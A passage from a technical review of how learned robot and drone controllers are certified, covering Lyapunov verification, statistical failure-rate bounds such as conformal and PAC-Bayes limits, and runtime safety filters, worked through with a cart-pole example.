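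In many dimensions, volume exaggerates both how much a certified region has grown and how far it falls short of its box. The last region grew 164-fold, which is equivalent to becoming only 1.9 times wider in each of eight directions. A ball that touches every wall of its box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 1.6% in eight, so a share of 1% for the planar quadrotor doesn't mean that the policy fails from the other 99%. For the partial-sensing result, the size of the box matters more than the share certified, because the box reaches only 10 cm above and below the target height. A certificate for part of such a box is little evidence that the policy can recover from a strong gust.

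The 49 s checking time depends on boxes from training, which took 1.5 hours. Started from scratch, the check took 144 s, and with partial sensing it had not finished after 12 hours. Training often took longer than with the earlier method, though for the quadrotor with partial sensing the total time was lower. Li and colleagues report a fivefold speed-up for the planar quadrotor, far below the factor of 80 in the table.

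### Why the cost climbs with the number of dimensions

The linear bounds are tight only when a box is short in every direction that affects them. Halving every side of a box gives 4 boxes in two dimensions, 64 in six and 256 in eight. The verifier checked about 18,000 boxes for the cart-pole, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with partial sensing.

Partial sensing makes the proof take more computation because it has to cover errors in the state estimate as well as the state. The quadrotor's sensor measures distances along six rays, and a network estimates four state variables from them, so the proof covers eight dimensions. Policies with memory add even more. If a cart-pole policy reads the last ten samples of four measurements and one command, those 50 numbers become part of the state. A walking robot with 12 joints has 36 state variables even without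 memory.

Shi and colleagues say the main limit of their method, and of earlier ones, is that it is restricted to low-dimensional systems. They suggest splitting on what happens inside the networks instead of only on the state, but have not tried this for these problems. For a large plant, an engineer can also separate the unstable motions from the stable ones, as some of the data-collection methods do, then prove stability for the unstable motions and treat the rest as a bounded error.

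### Proofs that hold for a set of plants

All of the proofs so far assume that the equations are exact. Allowing for bounded disturbances takes a small change. Let ψ(w) limit how much a disturbance w can add to V in one step:

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w).

If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, any state with V ≤ ρ is followed by one with V at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the plant stays in the region. The verifier checks the inequality over a box with extra dimensions for w.

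An unknown part of the plant is harder, because its output depends on what goes into it. Let v be the signal that enters the unknown part and w the signal that comes out. A *quadratic constraint* limits the pair by

[v w] M [v w]ᵀ ≥ 0

at every instant, where M is a fixed symmetric matrix. For a motor whose force may be wrong by up to 25% of the command, M has 0.0625 and −1 on its diagonal, and the constraint becomes |w| ≤ 0.25|v|.

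*Dissipativity* extends Lyapunov's condition to performance. V, now called a storage function, must satisfy

V(x_next) − V(x) ≤ s(d, e),

where d is an outside disturbance, e is the error to keep small, and s is the *supply rate*. With s = 0, this is a stability condition. With s = γ²|d|² − |e|², adding up the inequality over a run shows that the total squared error is at most γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus V at the start. The plant is *robustly dissipative* on a region if the inequality holds for every w that the quadratic constraint allows and none of them can push the state out of the region.

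In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) tested two ways to prove where a learned policy is stable, using a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The classical way uses quadratic constraints to describe both the model error and the known nonlinearities, which are the sine and the motor's limit. Because everything is then quadratic, a solver for *linear matrix inequalities* takes only seconds. But the proof must also cover many functions other than the sine, including some that make the pendulum harder to control. The other way gives the verifier α,β-CROWN the true equations and one extra input between −1 and 1, which sets how much of the 25% model error occurs.

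| Method, with 25% input uncertainty | Certified area (rad × rad/s) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Same controller and V, checked directly | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Same controller, V trained | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Controller and V trained together | 8.1 | 115 min |

Checking the true equations gave most of the improvement, enlarging the region 7.6 times without any training. Training V and the controller together added another 35%. An engineer with a working controller should therefore try the direct check first.

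The paper's largest improvement, 78-fold, comes from a different experiment, where the controller had to limit the effect of an outside torque. With a certified γ of 100 and a torque of up to 0.075 Nm, the bound allows a sustained error of 7.5 in mixed units of rad and rad/s. For comparison, a full turn is 6.3 rad. The useful part of the certificate is the region that the pendulum never leaves.

The 25% uncertainty covers a motor that is up to 25% too weak or too strong, including one whose strength changes over time. Covering this range shrinks the certified region. For the hand-worked pole policy, allowing for a motor that might be 25% weak reduces the region from 0.28 to 0.187 rad, and no controller could do better than 0.229 rad.

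The uncertainty omits motor lag and any error that persists when the command is zero, such as wind or friction. When the command passes through zero, a lagging motor is still pushing, so the error at that instant exceeds any percentage of the command. The small-gain theorem can handle lag because it limits the error over a whole run instead of at each instant. *Integral* quadratic constraints do the same, but Junnarkar and colleagues leave them to future work. This is a serious gap for the cart, because lag was the most damaging entry in its uncertainty set.

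### Policies that are stable by construction

Instead of checking a finished policy, designers can restrict training to policies that can't destabilise the model. The classical tool for this is the *Youla parametrisation*, which needs a simple controller that already stabilises the plant and a model that runs alongside the plant. The learned part receives only the difference between the measured and predicted states, and adds its output q to the controller's command.

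For the pole, take a = 2gz + q and a predictor

ẑ' = λ(ẑ − a/g) + L(z − ẑ), with L > λ.

If an outside disturbance d acts on z, the prediction error e = z − ẑ follows

e' = −(L − λ)e + d.

The command has cancelled out, so the learned part cannot change its own input, and there is no feedback loop through it that could go unstable. As long as it turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs, z stays bounded too, because z' = −λz − (λ/g)q + d. In the residual reinforcement learning described earlier, by contrast, the learned term reads the state, which its own output affects. For a linear plant, requiring the learned part to be stable and unable to affect its own input excludes no stabilising controller, because each one corresponds to some stable choice of the learned part.

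The learned part must therefore be stable for every value of its weights, which a *recurrent equilibrium network* is designed to ensure. The network has an internal memory and a layer whose output w solves an equation of the form w = σ(Dw + Cx + Ee), where x is the memory, e is the input and σ is the activation function. A formula converts any list of real numbers into weights for which the effect of the initial memory dies out and the network's gain stays below a chosen limit. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the numbers without a verifier or a search for counterexamples, and the amount of computation doesn't explode with dimension.

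However, this guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the motor delivers 25% less than the command, the error equation gains a term proportional to a, and the loop through the learned part closes again. With L = 3λ, the small-gain theorem then guarantees stability only if the learned part's gain is below 39 m/s² per radian, twice the gain of the simple controller. This limit moves closer to zero as uncertainty about the model grows.

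The derivation also assumes that the motor delivers the full command a. A learned part that demands too much can therefore still make the pole fall, so the engineer has to limit q and separately certify a region of stability. Nonlinear plants need a base controller and a predictor that work over the whole operating range, and finding these may be most of the work. Stability does not guarantee that the trained policy performs well.

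### Proofs about a learned model

When the equations come from data, the verifier proves something about the learned model f̂, and the proof must then carry over to the plant. If the model's error at a state is at most E, the true rate of change of V satisfies

V' ≤ ∇V·f̂ + |∇V|·E.

The proof for the model also holds for the real system wherever the decrease in V under the model exceeds |∇V|·E. In the hand-worked example, the smallest margin, 0.026, allows for an error of 0.25 m/s² in the cart's acceleration. Close to the target the margin is smaller, so the proof shows only that z ends up within 0.017 rad.

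The bound E has to hold between the data points. If the model fits the samples to within ε, and the slopes of the plant and of the model add up to at most K, then at a distance r from the nearest sample

E ≤ ε + K·r.

With ε = 0.1 m/s² and K = 10 m/s² per radian, every state needs a sample within 0.015 rad. Along z alone, 19 samples are enough, but covering four state variables equally finely takes 130,000.

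Prior knowledge can replace much of this data. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that the plant has the form x' = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions, such as sines and products, and only the matrix A is unknown. If the noise in the measured rates of change is limited by a matrix Δ, the data rule out all but a bounded set of matrices. Hu and colleagues train V and the policy so that V falls for every remaining one. Their condition implies

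∇V·f̂ + |∇V·Δ|·|Z₀⁺Z(x, u)| < 0,

where Z₀ holds the values of Z at the samples and Z₀⁺ is its right inverse. The second term is the price of the noise. If the designer knows only a limit on the noise in each sample, Δ grows with the square root of the number of samples, which cancels the benefit of a longer recording. More varied inputs do help.

One study used 50 samples from a noise-free simulation to identify a model of a magnet that holds up an 84 g iron ball, then trained a policy with a voltage limit. An interval-based solver proved that the Lyapunov function V decreases everywhere in the box of states considered, except in a small neighbourhood of the target. The argument for that neighbourhood used the linearised plant and a bound on how strongly the true equations curve away from it. The study estimated the bound as the largest curvature among densely drawn samples, so this last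 step is strong evidence but not a proof.

The 50 samples used states and voltages drawn at random from the whole box. On a real magnet, the data would have to come from a loop that is already stable. The list Z must also contain every function needed to describe the plant. No list can do this for a plant with hidden memory, such as the cart's motor with its protection circuit.

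## Estimating the failure rate from test runs

Some plants have too many state variables for a stability proof, and a company that buys a controller may receive only a sealed program. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a buyer who can only give the controller states and read its commands. The buyer can still run the controller many times, count the failures and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

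### Clean runs

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this chance drops to 5%, since any larger p would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure, 1% after 299 and 0.1% after 2,995. If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson limit is the failure rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. One failure in 299 runs raises the limit to 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes a total of 473 runs with no second failure.

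The tester has to define failure before starting. GS and colleagues count a run as failed if it misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, because otherwise a policy could keep a clean safety record by ending every run early. The length of a run matters too. For the pole, 2,995 runs of 10 s without a failure take over eight hours and give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate per run. If an hour of use is like 360 such runs, a failure rate of 0.1% per run means the pole falls in 30% of hours.

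Test runs are easy to make independent in a simulator, which can start each one from a new random state with new noise. On hardware, *Physical AI* warns that a shared set-up, operator or continuous session can correlate the trials. Three hundred runs with one motor also can't show how the failure rate varies between motors.

The policy must also stay fixed. Suppose a team tests policies that each fail 1% of the time and stops when one passes all 299 runs. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, so after 14 policies the team has probably certified one by chance. The policy it picks needs a fresh set of runs.

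Robotics researchers usually run far fewer tests. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, put the usual number at 20 to 40 hardware trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 trials to estimate one success rate to within ten percentage points.

### Conformal prediction

A count of falls ignores how close each run came to falling. *Conformal prediction* uses a measured score instead:

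1. Train the model or controller, then freeze it.
2. Collect m new calibration runs and give each a score, such as the largest |z| during the run.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, q, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. Predict that the next run's score will be at most q, with probability at least 1 − α.

With 99 runs and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest peak of |z| is 0.12 rad, the next run stays within 0.12 rad with probability at least 90%. This holds without a model of the noise, as long as the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

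The 90% probability is an average over possible sets of calibration runs as well as possible next runs. The true coverage varies from one set of 99 calibration runs to another, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around 90%. The 90% is also an average over conditions. If four runs in five take place in still air, the limit could hold in all of those but only half of the windy ones.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

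The two methods above need new runs after training. A *PAC-Bayes* bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") comes from the training runs themselves, with a penalty for how much the policy has adapted to them. The designer first fixes a probability distribution P₀ over policies, for example a normal distribution over the network's weights, without looking at the data. Training on n random environments then produces another distribution, P. The form used by Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, becomes the following for costs between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

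average cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ),

where KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved P away from P₀. With n = 1,000, δ = 1% and a KL of 10, the penalty is 0.104, so a policy that never failed in training gets a failure limit of 10%. A sharper form gives about (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n when training had no failures, which is 1.9% here. A thousand new clean runs would give 0.5% at the same confidence.

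The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of the training environments. The cost is an average over new environments and over policies drawn at random from P, so the result does not bound the cost for any particular room or fixed policy. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) trained a small drone on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses and got a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, which agrees with the guarantee but fits any true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

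### Guarantees for robots with unknown dynamics

*Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for whole paths of under-actuated robots with unknown, noisy dynamics. The method uses recordings to learn a model, a limit on the model's error that varies with the state, and a controller that pulls the robot back towards its planned path. The robot then stays inside a tube around that path. The planner rejects any path whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the "trusted domain" near the data.

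The error limit must also hold between the data points. To check this, Knuth and colleagues drew many batches of samples, kept the largest violation in each, and fitted the distribution that such maxima tend to follow (*extreme value theory*). If the fitted distribution has a finite upper end, a margin based on it covers the worst case. The method estimates five constants this way, each at 99% confidence, so the guarantee holds with confidence 0.99⁵ = 95%. This probability is over the samples used for the estimates.

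A wheeled robot completed 24 runs among barrels without a collision. When the planner checked only the planned path and not the tube around it, the robot hit a barrel in 40% of runs. A small quadrotor stayed within its tubes in 60 flights. The method's weak point is its assumption that the noise has a hard maximum, which no finite sample can confirm.

Later work drops that assumption by using conformal prediction. In *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the tubes contained 96.7% of 245 simulated paths. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (D'Silva and Tsukamoto, 2026) reports 15 flights of a small quadrotor among obstacles, with a tube meant to hold with 90% probability. The quadrotor stayed inside every time, but a tube that failed in 10% of flights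 would still pass this test 21% of the time. The 20 calibration runs used noise from a normal distribution fitted to trial flights, although the real noise wasn't normal.

Hirano and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, tested a flapping-wing drone. To keep the failure probability over a run of K steps to at most α, they allow each step a failure probability of α/K. For 100 steps and α = 10%, that is 0.1% per step, which needs at least 999 calibration scores. The drone's error stayed below the bound on every circle it flew, but the bound was very loose. The circles had a radius of 0.5 m, while one term of the bound was 0.94, in units that mix metres with entries of a rotation matrix. The calibration data came from a learned simulator of the drone. They warn that large disturbances or worn hardware could invalidate the guarantee.

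### A failure the simulator leaves out

Clean-run limits, conformal limits and PAC-Bayes bounds all assume that the test runs and real use come from the same distribution. Suppose that in 1 real flight in 10,000, vibration works a connector loose and the drone crashes. If a team computes all three bounds from a million simulated flights without a failure, none of them will account for these crashes, because the simulator doesn't model connectors.

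| Bound | Limit on paper | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs, 95% confidence | 1 crash in 330,000 flights | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conformal, for an error above the largest in calibration | 1 in 1,000,000 | at least 1 in 10,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, sharper form, 95% confidence, KL of 10 | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but every limit is too low for the real drone. More simulated flights would only lower the limits further. Over 100,000 real flights, the team should expect about ten crashes, while the first limit implies at most 0.3.

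Looser bounds still hold, because the connector fault changes the coverage of a 90% conformal limit by at most 0.01 percentage points. A thousand flights of the real drone without a failure would also give a true limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, although a thousand flights have a 90% chance of missing the fault. It takes about 30,000 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In practice, a very small limit nearly always comes from a simulator, and a rare failure mode missing from the simulator can make that limit false.

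Some missing modes in real systems are much less rare. In *OmniXtreme* (2026), a humanoid performed extreme motions reliably in simulation, but some hard landings on the real robot triggered motor overcurrent or battery undervoltage protection. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a humanoid that consistently fell when told to walk backwards. The researchers tuned the simulator to match hardware recordings, but the recordings contained no successful backward steps and the tuned simulator couldn't reproduce the fall. Policies retrained in it kept failing in the same way.

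### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

One fix is to make the bound hold for every distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. Herceg and Antunes measure this distance by how far, on average, the disturbances would have to move to turn one distribution into the other (the *1-Wasserstein distance*). If the distance is at most ρ, the PAC-Bayes bound grows by ρ·L, where L is the fastest rate at which the cost can rise as the disturbance changes.

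Herceg and Antunes simulated a simple linear plant for ten steps with shifted disturbances. The ordinary bound was too low for every training set size, but the robust bound with ρ = 0.08 held. The controller trained on the robust bound also had a lower cost on the shifted data. The theory assumes known linear dynamics, and they chose a test shift within the allowed distance.

This doesn't help much with the loose connector. A crash is a jump from 0 to 1, so it has no finite L, and one crash in 10,000 flights barely changes an average cost. For failure rates the natural distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most d, the failure rate in use exceeds the rate in testing by at most d. But for the connector d is at least 0.0001, so to choose d the engineer must already know roughly how often the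 unknown fault occurs.

D'Silva and Tsukamoto's weighted version of conformal prediction subtracts a gap based on such distances, but they concede that nobody can know the gap in advance. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that the shift is hard to estimate from data in high dimensions, and that errors in the estimate invalidate the guarantee.

### Searching the simulator for rare failures

Most runs in a random simulation test easy cases. *Importance sampling* draws hard cases more often and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that case x occurs in use and q(x) is the probability of drawing it for a test.

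Suppose a push changes the pole's z by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.08 rad, and the pole falls if z passes 0.306 rad. A fall then happens in about 1 run in 15,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably show no falls. If the tester centres the pushes on 0.306 rad instead, half the runs end in a fall. To correct for the larger pushes, a fall right at the limit counts as 0.0007 of a fall. With 1,000 such runs, the tester can estimate the failure rate with a typical error of 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 3.5 million runs to match that.

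The estimated failure rate depends on the assumed distribution p. If the real standard deviation is 0.10 rad, the true rate is 17 times higher than the estimate. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that classical importance sampling requires a known distribution, which is rarely available in realistic tests of autonomous systems.

A search has fewer requirements if it only needs to find failures, not estimate their rate. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random simulation found none. But failures found in a simulator often don't occur on the real machine. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) therefore uses a limited number of tests on the target system to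 learn where the simulator's predictions are wrong, and picks the next tests accordingly. On driving, manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. Searching a simulator can't reveal failures whose causes it doesn't model, such as a loose connector.

### Correcting the simulator with hardware tests

Badithela and colleagues pair each of n real trials with a simulated trial of the same situation, and add N further simulations. Let Y be a real score and f the simulated one, both between 0 and 1. Their estimate of the real average is

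mean of (Y − f) over the n pairs + mean of f over all n + N simulations.

The first term corrects the simulator's bias. The confidence interval is valid for any sample size if the situations are random draws from those the robot will meet in use.

One study tested two policies that pick up objects with a robot arm, using 60 paired trials. For one policy, whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Getting an interval this narrow with hardware alone would have taken over 25% more trials. The saving was about 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at −0.05.

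The method reduces the number of trials needed, but a few trials still can't establish a very low limit on the failure rate. Even if real and simulated outcomes agree in all 60 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of situations, by the same formula used for runs without failures. Unlike a limit from simulation alone, this interval allows for faults the simulator omits, such as the loose connector.

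### Reading "safe with probability 1 − δ"

A full statement of the failure rate has two numbers, for example "at most 1% of runs fail, with 95% confidence". The 1% is the limit on the failure rate in future runs. The 95% means that if the team repeated the entire test many times, the computed limit would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repeats. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) has the user set both numbers separately. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls them two layers of probability. When a paper gives only one number, the reader has to work out whether it is the share of safe runs, the confidence in the tests, or, as in conformal prediction, a single probability over both, but it is never the probability that this particular controller is safe.

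The number also needs a time span. Like the safety level of Brogat-Motte and colleagues, D'Silva and Tsukamoto's 90% applies to each time step (750 per flight), not to the whole flight.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. After 299 runs without a fall, the full claim is that, from starts and pushes like those tested, at most 1% of 10 s runs on this cart end in a fall, and the method used to calculate this limit is wrong at most 5% of the time. If the runs were simulated, the claim covers only the simulated cart.

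## Checking commands at run time and switching to a backup controller

A *safety filter* checks the policy's commands during operation, in addition to the proofs and test runs done before the plant goes into use. It tests each command against the plant's current state before the command reaches the motor. If the command is safe, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes one that keeps the plant recoverable. The policy can be any network because the safety argument doesn't depend on it. The argument still requires a model of the plant and a bound on what that model omits.

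### The smallest change that keeps the plant safe

Most filters solve a small optimisation at every step. If u_des is the policy's command, the filter applies the u that solves

minimise |u − u_des|² over the allowed inputs, subject to u being safe in the current state x.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into three parts: a monitor that tests each command, a fallback policy that can keep the plant inside a safe set, and a rule for what to apply when a command fails the test. The plant stays safe indefinitely if it starts in that safe set and the filter rejects every command that fails the test.

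Suppose something pushes the pole with an unknown strength w of up to 0.5 m/s², measured as the cart acceleration that would cancel its effect on z. Then

z' = λ(z − (a − w)/g).

The designer sets the safe limit at z = 0.25 rad. This is just inside 0.255 rad, the largest z from which the motor can save the pole against a steady push of this size. Let h = 0.25 − z be the remaining margin. The filter lets the margin shrink at a rate of at most 5 per second, so h' ≥ −5h. For the worst push this becomes

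a ≥ gz − (5g/λ)(0.25 − z) + 0.5.

At z = 0.2 the filter requires a ≥ 1.68 m/s². It leaves a command of 2.2 unchanged and raises a command of 1.0 to 1.68. At the limit it requires 2.95 m/s², which the cart can deliver. A mirror-image condition covers negative z.

The filter never changes the policy a = 2gz, because that policy always meets the condition. It modifies the earlier policy that added a cart-centring term and let the pole fall. At z = 0.25, that policy commanded 2.1 m/s², which the filter raises to 2.95 m/s².

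If the push is really 1.0 m/s², holding z at the limit takes 3.45 m/s², but the motor can supply only 3. The pole is lost before z reaches the limit, because against a steady push of 1.0 the motor can save it only below z = 0.204. At that point the filter requires just 1.78 m/s². The algebra and the code are both correct, but the guarantee fails when the residual exceeds its assumed bound. A designer who allowed for a push of 1.0 from the start could set the limit at 0.20 rad, where the filter would require 2.96 m/s². This would shrink the policy's working range by a fifth.

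### Four ways to define a safe command

*Reachability on a grid* computes the largest safe set there is. Let l(x) be the distance to failure, negative once the plant has failed. For each state, a program computes

V(x) = the largest value, over all allowed commands, of the smallest l along the resulting path.

A state is safe if V(x) ≥ 0. The program works backwards over a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10⁴ points for the pole's angle and speed, 10⁸ once it includes the cart, and 10²⁴ for a drone with 12 state variables. The simplest filter of this kind passes the policy's commands through unchanged until V reaches zero, then applies the command that raises V fastest. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a variant that lets V fall gradually while the plant is far from danger, so the filter acts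 earlier and more gently.

A *control barrier function* is a function h that is positive inside a chosen safe set, and for which some allowed input always satisfies h' ≥ −α·h. The pole's filter is of this type. It needs very little computation at run time, but finding a valid h can be hard. For the pole, a simple limit on the angle, h = 0.25 − θ, fails because the motor doesn't affect θ' directly. A *high-order* barrier applies the condition twice to deal with this. It first requires θ' ≤ α₁(0.25 − θ), then picks the input that maintains this. With α₁ = λ, the first requirement is the same as z ≤ 0.25. With α₁ = 10 per second, it allows an upright pole to fall at 2 rad/s, where z = 0.64 and no motor of this size can save it. Wang and colleagues say that input limits are the main complication in designing barriers by hand.

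A *predictive filter* plans a backup trajectory at every step. It looks for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to u_des, respects the constraints and ends, after a horizon T, in a small terminal set where a simple controller is known to work. For the pole, that set can be |z| ≤ 0.153, where a = 2gz stays within the motor's limit. The filter can then save the pole from

|z| ≤ 0.306 − 0.153·exp(−λT),

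which is 0.236 rad for a horizon of 0.25 s and 0.274 rad for 0.5 s. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that such a safe set also attracts states from outside it, so the plant can recover from some disturbances that the model omits.

*Shielding* replaces the planning with a simulation of one step of the policy followed by a fixed backup controller. If the simulated plant stays safe and reaches the terminal set, the program accepts the policy's command. Otherwise, it applies the backup's command. This takes less computation, but the safe set depends on the backup. With a horizon of 0.5 s, the backup a = 2gz can recover the pole from angles up to 0.274 rad, while the weaker a = 1.2gz can recover it only from angles up to 0.209 rad.

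The last column gives the largest recoverable z for an ideal motor and no push.

| Method | Condition for a safe command | Main cost | Size of the safe set | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid reachability | V stays at or above 0 | computing V, exponential in the number of state variables | the largest possible, up to grid error | 0.306 rad |
| Barrier function | h' ≥ −α·h | finding a valid h | the set that h describes | the chosen limit, up to 0.306 rad |
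| Predictive filter | a safe plan to the terminal set exists | an optimisation at every step | grows with the horizon | 0.274 rad for 0.5 s |
| Shielding | the simulated backup reaches the terminal set | a simulation at every step | the states this backup can save | 0.209 or 0.274 rad for 0.5 s |

Schoellig and colleagues add that when the plant and constraints are linear, the predictive filter's optimisation is a quadratic program, which is quick to solve. For nonlinear plants, the optimisation is harder and may have several local solutions. Wang and colleagues recommend the classical methods when the plant has few state variables and known equations, and learned versions of V or h for large plants. If the plant is available only as a black box, they suggest learning V by reinforcement learning. A learned V or h is an approximation, so it must be verified separately before it can support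 a guarantee.

A shield can also reject good commands. Suppose the policy is a = 2gz, the backup is the weak one, and z = 0.23. The policy would bring the pole back at full effort. But after one 20 ms step z is still 0.225, and the backup can't recover the pole from there in time, so the shield applies the backup's worse command instead. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, trace this to the common design choice of judging safety by the backup manoeuvre even when the policy itself might have stayed safe. The *gatekeeper* method reduces the problem by searching for the longest time that the plant can follow the policy before switching to the backup. In the example, 0.1 s of the policy brings z down to 0.202, from which the weak backup works, so gatekeeper accepts the command. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the policy's command in every state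 where the ordinary shield does. How many more states it accepts the command in depends on how far ahead it searches.

### Simplex and the aviation standard

*Simplex*, an older arrangement, switches controllers instead of adjusting commands. It has a monitor that watches the plant, a switch, and a simple trusted controller. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline that takes over when the plant approaches a safety limit. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the baseline. For the pole, a few lines of code can estimate z, compare it with a threshold, and apply a = 2gz. The X-29's analogue channels, with their very basic control laws, served a similar purpose.

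*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an aviation example, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS, whose trusted controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The paper also describes a looser approach in which the backup is not verified in advance. The computer simulates the backup during flight and stores each safe trajectory, so the aircraft can always revert to the last one.

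ASTM F3269 is the aviation standard for this kind of design. ASTM International, a standards body, first published it in 2017 for drones and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. Its term for the unverified part, which could be a learned policy, is the *complex function*. A safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround it, and developers must show that these surrounding parts are reliable enough for the aircraft's use. The standard sets out this architecture but can't specify the threshold at which a particular aircraft should switch, which is difficult to set for an unstable plant.

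The switch is also harder to design for an unstable plant because there is no safe "off" state. The trusted controller takes over while the plant is moving, perhaps quickly, and must recover from whatever state the policy left it in. A threshold on the pole's angle alone would not be enough, because the pole could be within the threshold but falling too fast for the controller to catch.

### Barrier conditions with a learned residual

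The bound of 0.5 m/s² makes the filter cautious even when nothing is pushing. A learned estimate of the push can reduce this caution. If ŵ is the estimate and D bounds its error, the pole's condition becomes

a ≥ gz − (5g/λ)(0.25 − z) + ŵ + D.

The term D makes the condition *robust* and the changing estimate ŵ makes it *adaptive*. With ŵ = 0 and D = 0.1, the filter requires 1.28 m/s² at z = 0.2 instead of 1.68. But learning can't add motor force. If the estimate is 1.0 ± 0.1 m/s², the largest limit the motor can hold is 0.194 rad, so the filter must also move its limit inward.

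Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, tested the adaptive term without D. They flew a 38 g drone in an 18 km/h wind from a fan. The drone had to stay at least 1 m from a point while following a circle that passed closer than that. The nominal model treated the drone as a point mass. They learned the residual with a *neural ODE*, a differential equation in which a small network supplies the missing term. They trained the network to fit recorded paths, much as Guo and colleagues did.

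Pan and colleagues counted violations only on the two parts of the circle where the wind had the most effect. On those parts, the plain barrier kept the drone out of the zone when there was no wind, but with wind the drone spent 31% of its time inside. The network that learned during the flight raised this slightly, to 35%, because the drone flew on poor early estimates while the network trained. A network trained beforehand on 350 s of flight reduced it to 16%. In timing tests on simulated data, training a network of the size that flew took 1.3 s per update, long enough for an error on the pole to grow 64-fold.

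The follow-up, *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026), adds the term D and sets it by a version of conformal prediction that gives recent errors more weight. The filter computes a command 100 times a second, D changes 10 times a second, and a new network arrives about twice a second. The errors that set D come only from data recorded after the current network finished training, because errors on its training data could make the network look more accurate than it is.

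In simulation, the drone never entered the forbidden zone, although the target coverage was only 60%. The real drone flew figure-eights past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind, with a target coverage of 90%. The results are averages over five trials.

| Filter | Time inside the 1 m zone | Mean distance from its edge |
|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive barriers with a fixed formula for the wind | 53% | 0.06 m |
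| Network learning online, first update after about 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Network learning online, first update after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Network trained beforehand on 150 s of flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| The same network after 150 s more | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The learned filters did far better than the adaptive ones, but the robust barrier with no learned model had the fewest violations. Learning made it possible to fly closer to the obstacles. The drop from 35% to about 1% doesn't measure the effect of D alone, because the two experiments used different winds and paths, and the 35% covers only the windiest parts of the circle.

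The proof needs limits on how steeply the true and learned residuals can change, a smoothness assumption similar to the one used in safe exploration. In simulation, the version of D with the full proof was so large that the drone stayed over 1 m from the zone's edge in most tests. The real flights therefore used an approximation that estimates the residual from differences between successive measurements. The 90% figure also applies to the residual at each moment, not to a whole flight.

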